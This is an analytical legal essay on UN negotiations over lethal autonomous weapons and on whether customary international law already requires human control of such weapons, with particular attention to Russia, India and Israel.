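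Løvold gives the most detailed account of the following days. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and another replaced "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". A further sentence suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

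On Friday night, supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced the proposed protocol with an instrument that would contain binding and non-binding provisions and was presumed to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. By about two in the morning, the draft no longer committed anyone to a treaty and proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the conference dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

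Russia objected to the second phrase even though the full title of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than it seems, because the General Assembly also used "elaborate" in 2019 when, on Russia's initiative, it created the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime. But that committee was instructed to produce a convention. The Geneva group must produce an instrument whose legal status is undecided, and any party can later refuse to adopt it as a protocol.

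Løvold thought Russia and the United States had got the non-committal process they wanted, and that states serious about regulation must now go elsewhere. A diplomat who attended was less gloomy in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The diplomat said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that it remained possible, and that the new mandate was short.

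Løvold openly favours a treaty, and his report that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations is based on hallway talk. But Reuters also called the outcome "weakened by opposition from Russia", and the Associated Press blamed Russian opposition too in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026). Løvold says the United States also weakened the text and gained from the result, but he is less specific about its role, and the objections he reports from the last hours are Russia's.

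Reuters lists Israel with Russia and the United States among the arms producers that opposed binding rules, which around 100 countries supported. This matches Israel's vote three weeks earlier against advancing to negotiations, but Reuters does not attribute any particular deletion or delay to Israel. None of these accounts names India as an opponent. India's silence is hard to interpret, because under consensus a government that dislikes a proposal can let others object. While Russia refused the word "negotiate", India and Israel did not have to say whether they would accept it.

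## Whether a customary rule of human control can form despite them

A customary rule requiring human control over the use of force could bind Russia, India and Israel even if they never join a treaty on autonomous weapons. If such a rule already exists or is forming, the lack of a treaty matters less.

### The claim and its critics

In its simplest form, a customary rule of human control would require every state to keep people in control of its weapons' use of force, even if it has joined no treaty on the subject. But it is unclear what "control" means. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, describes three readings that governments might adopt. One government could require a person to approve each action a weapon takes, another could accept a person who watches and can veto, and a third could regard the original programming as enough. A warship's gun in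 automatic mode would break a rule that required approval but satisfy one that required only supervision, and hardly any weapon would break a rule that counted programming as control.

Crootof reported that the lack of opposition to the principle had led some to conclude that it was already custom, either as a new rule or as an old one only recently recognised. She quoted the philosopher Peter Asaro, who more cautiously called it "an emerging norm". According to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box*, the British campaign group Article 36 made the more demanding claim that international law requires meaningful human control over individual attacks.

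Human Rights Watch relies on the Martens Clause, which appears in the Geneva Conventions and other treaties. Under the clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience even where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons without meaningful human control would violate both. If so, the practice of armies would matter less, because a weapon could violate public conscience even if many armies used it. But lawyers dispute whether the clause alone can outlaw a weapon, and Russia denies that it can.

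Israel denies the claim most plainly. It said in 2024 that no requirement in international law refers to human control over weapons. Writers who doubt the claim tend to be less direct. *Autonomous control is human control*, an ICRC blog post that followed a legal roundtable in Melbourne, suggests that it might be useful to recognise a minimum level of human involvement as a separate requirement if the ethical arguments for it proved persuasive, which would be unnecessary if the law already contained one. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, calls the commitment to human control a "soft legal norm" that states have accepted in voluntary declarations and principles, but thinks it has a basis in binding law.

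### How lawyers identify a custom

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the accepted method for identifying custom in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission requires separate evidence of practice and of *opinio juris*, or acceptance as law. The practice must be representative, and there is no minimum period, though custom cannot form instantly. For *opinio juris*, the Commission looks for "broad and representative acceptance, together with no or little objection".

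A government's public statement that the law requires or forbids something is the clearest evidence that it accepts a legal rule. A statement that no such rule exists can cancel out practice that looks like obedience. Neither the conduct of campaign groups nor statements by the ICRC count as practice, though both may influence states. This excludes some of the strongest language on human control, such as the call for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation" in a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

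The 1969 judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* shows how demanding the test for a customary rule is. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom obliged West Germany to accept seabed boundaries drawn by equidistance, a method laid down in a treaty it had not ratified. The Court required practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform", including among states whose interests were specially affected. Some fifteen boundaries had been drawn by equidistance, but more than half of the states concerned had joined the treaty or soon would. For the rest, the Court found "not a shred of evidence" that they had felt a legal duty to use the method.

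The Court also doubted that the treaty provision could serve as a general rule, partly because states still disagreed about what its exception for "special circumstances" meant. Human control has a similar defect, as ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* describes a general consensus on keeping it but no agreement on its nature. Governments use the phrase to mean different things, including approval, supervision and careful programming, so they have not accepted the same rule.

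Supporters can reply that the law of war contains other vague rules. Crootof notes that the ban on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" is also imprecise, and thinks that vagueness can help, because states often agree on a principle first and work out its content later. Proportionality is vague too, since nobody can say exactly when civilian harm becomes excessive. But states accept that the duty of proportionality exists and argue about particular attacks, while they still disagree about whether a duty of human control includes watching the weapon after launch.

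### Whether "existing law is enough" denies the rule

When a state opposes a treaty because it considers existing law sufficient, it may mean that the law already requires human control and a treaty would only repeat it, or that the law does not require human control and should not. Opposition to a treaty does not show which it means.

Both readings can start from the premise that international law is "technologically neutral", as the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* puts it. A sceptic could conclude that the law allows a machine to do any share of the work as long as the attack is lawful. The ICRC also calls the rules technology neutral, but it notes that some are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It argues that because states and armed groups can act only through people, people must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for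 that judgement, even if machines do some of the technical work.

The ICRC's argument interprets rules that already bind all three states, so it does not depend on a new custom, and it is far too late for them to object to those rules. The Commission accepts such deductions as an aid, with caution, where the rule in question falls under broader rules that rest on practice. But this deduction yields only a modest duty, which a commander meets by properly judging, before launch, every strike the weapon might make, even if nobody watches the weapon afterwards. A duty to supervise can be deduced only by showing that lawful use is impossible without supervision, and that depends on where the commander sends the weapon.

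Russia's statements are compatible with a modest duty of human control. Russia calls such control important for compliance with international humanitarian law but insists that each state choose its form. According to the International Law Commission, practice that states feel free to follow or disregard does not create custom, unless the rule itself allows that choice. A rule could require control and leave its form to each state, and Russia has not clearly rejected such a rule. The rule would have little effect, though, because Russia counts reliable design and trained staff as control.

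India objects that a treaty is premature, but that objection is about when to write rules down and shows little about what India thinks custom requires. Its preference for "human judgement" fits the ICRC's argument well. Israel comes closest to rejecting the rule outright, but it objects only to a separate duty of control, so even its 2024 statement does not contradict the ICRC's deduction.

### What the resolutions can prove

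Supporters of a treaty also face a difficulty, because asking for a new rule can suggest that the rule does not yet exist. The ICJ (1996) reasoned this way in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Since 1961 the General Assembly had adopted a long series of resolutions declaring their use illegal. The Court accepted that resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*, depending on their content and how the Assembly adopted them, but it found that these fell short because several had passed "with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions".

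The Court also noted that the first resolution had applied general rules of war to nuclear weapons. If a specific ban had existed, the Assembly could have cited it. The Court took the Assembly's yearly requests for a convention as a sign that many states wanted a ban. It concluded that tension between an emerging *opinio juris* and the continuing practice of nuclear deterrence hampered the development of a customary ban.

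The resolutions on autonomous weapons have met much less opposition than the nuclear resolutions did, with never more than six votes against, but their content is weaker. The nuclear resolutions called the use of a weapon a violation of the UN Charter, and even that did not establish a customary rule. The newer ones are mostly procedural, and a government can vote for them without holding any view on present law. No state voted against the 2025 paragraph affirming that international law applies, but it does not specify what the law requires of the person who launches a weapon.

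Some states told the Court that votes against the nuclear resolutions were irrelevant because the resolutions only confirmed existing rules. A supporter of human control could say the same of Russia's votes. The argument is persuasive when the rule is independently established, as the rule of distinction is, but it cannot prove a disputed rule because it assumes that the rule exists. After finding no specific customary rule on nuclear weapons, the Court turned to the general law of war, and a court asked about autonomous weapons could do the same.

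The votes against the resolutions are also weaker evidence because the resolutions are procedural. The Commission gives particular weight to explanations of vote, since states often vote for political reasons. Russia's explanation in 2025 did not single out the paragraph on the role of humans, so its vote is clearer evidence that it opposed the process than that it does not believe in a duty of human control.

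The expert group's September 2026 report is better evidence, because it states what users of these weapons must do and no party blocked it. The chair's April draft, quoted by JURIST, said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to make the use and effects of the weapons lawful. The adopted version kept both control and judgement. But this wording presents control as a way to comply with other rules, as Israel does. Turkey also declared that it did not recognise the "must" clauses as settled custom, and the Commission treats such declarations as possible evidence that a state has not accepted a rule. The Commission also says that a text from a body with limited membership usually carries less weight than one from the General Assembly.

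### Makers and users of the weapons

The Commission calls the practice of specially affected states "an indispensable factor" in deciding whether a practice is general. These are the states most involved in an activity or most likely to feel the effects of a rule. For example, no one could establish a rule on shipping without looking at what coastal states and the states that register ships do. Russia and Israel qualify because they make weapons with autonomous functions, and India qualifies at least as a buyer.

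Russia makes the AK-630M, a ship-mounted gun whose tracking and targeting Bode describes as "fully automatic". Crews supervise such weapons, but often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to let them fire. They sit idle for long periods and must then act at once on information from a system they may not fully understand. Bode says these problems contributed to the shooting down of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She concludes that states that buy and build such systems appear to accept a reduced human role.

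Israel Aerospace Industries makes the Harpy, an early loitering munition that attacks radars. Bode cites it as a weapon that can apply force without human intervention. According to TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, a later model, the Harop, can search an area for radar signals, choose a source and attack it. An operator can also direct the Harop, so owning one does not show how an army uses it.

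This matters for India, whose air force has bought Harops. In May 2025 India said it had struck Pakistani air defence radars, and Pakistan's army said it had shot down dozens of Harops. It is unclear from these statements whether an Indian operator chose each target, so the episode is weak evidence for or against a rule.

The examples from Russia and Israel rule out a custom that requires a person to approve every attack. Not only the sceptics follow this practice, as France and the United States make comparable ship defences. A custom of supervision has better support, because armies supervise most of these weapons, but mines and the Harpy do not fit it. Armies also usually limit where and against what they use such weapons, and the ICRC sees these limits as measures that help them comply with IHL. That is closer to a legal motive than habit is, but it supports limits on targets and places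 as much as a duty to supervise. The ICRC (2026) warns of a trend towards loosening these limits, and if it continues, the practice may become less uniform before any rule can form.

A dispute over a Turkish weapon shows how hard it is to find a legal motive. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces affiliated with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, to attack militias without human supervision. According to Bode, the manufacturer replied that an operator fully carries out the weapon's missions, although the company had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. If a government had denied the report because such an attack would be illegal, its denial would have been good evidence of *opinio juris*. But this denial came from a manufacturer, which may have been protecting its reputation, and the Commission does not count private companies' statements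 as state practice.

Critics of the doctrine of specially affected states object that it gives powerful states more influence over the law. The states that make advanced weapons are mostly rich or heavily armed, and if their practice counts for more, they can delay the rules meant to restrain them. Judge Stephen Schwebel's dissent in the nuclear case, which the disarmament group LASG reproduces, gives critics some reason for concern. In defending the legal weight of deterrence, he stressed that the states supporting it held "the bulk of the world's military and economic and financial and technological power", as well as much of its population.

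The Commission rejects this use of the doctrine and states that "specially affected" does not refer to relative power. Its example of foreign investment includes the countries that receive the money as well as those that send it. By the same logic, states that face autonomous weapons are specially affected too. Ukraine's practice and views would then matter alongside Russia's, as would those of Pakistan, which has called for a ban since 2013. This makes the doctrine fairer, but the practice of the states that make the weapons still counts as evidence.

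### Who could be exempt

A customary rule may not form if a significant number of states object to it. If it forms anyway, it binds every state except persistent objectors. The United Nations commentary gives the example of states that resisted a twelve-mile limit for territorial waters. They may have hoped to preserve a narrower limit for everyone, but in any case they did not want the wider one enforced against them.

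Three states are too few to stop a customary rule by number alone. But the practice behind a duty to supervise weapons after launch would be hard to call representative if Russia, Israel and the United States, all major producers, rejected the duty and acted accordingly. India's position has some influence because its acceptance would give a rule the support of one of the world's largest armed forces. Opposition from these states could not block the ICRC's more modest duty, because that duty follows from existing rules.

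A state is exempt from a customary rule only if it objected before the rule formed, in unambiguous terms and in a way that other states could know about. It must then maintain the objection without significant contradictions, although it need not repeat it on every occasion. The objector bears the burden of proof. The exemption also might not apply to a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

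Russia has the longest record of objection. It has publicly rejected a common standard of control since 2018 and has never voted for a resolution on these weapons. If a rule emerged that required a particular form of control, such as the power to stop a weapon after launch, Russia could make a strong case for exemption. Its case against a general duty of human control would be much weaker, because it has repeatedly affirmed that such control is necessary, and opposing a treaty does not automatically mean objecting to every rule the treaty might contain.

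Israel's objection is clearer but more recent. The United Nations published Israel's May 2024 denial, so other states knew of it. But in 2019 Israel had said only that human judgement would always be part of the process, which is not an objection. If a rule had already formed before 2024, Israel's denial probably came too late. If the rule is still forming, Israel can qualify as a persistent objector by maintaining its position. Its abstentions in 2023 and 2024 need not count against it, since a clear statement is enough. Israel also let the Geneva group adopt texts that call for control. It can explain this by distinguishing control as a means of compliance from control as a separate duty, but that explanation becomes harder to sustain as the texts become firmer.

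India would find it very hard to show that it has objected persistently. Its vote against the 2023 resolution did not clearly reject human control, and the reasons it gave for abstaining a year later mainly concerned the forum and the scope of the text. Even if the first vote counts as an objection, India did not maintain it. It voted for the 2025 resolution and in 2026 accepted an expert report that included both control and judgement. Under the Commission's test, a state that abandons its objection, expressly or otherwise, becomes bound by the rule.

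Neither India's earlier no vote nor its later yes vote proves whether it accepts a customary duty. If no rule has formed, India can still object, but it would then have to explain why it had welcomed the 2026 text.
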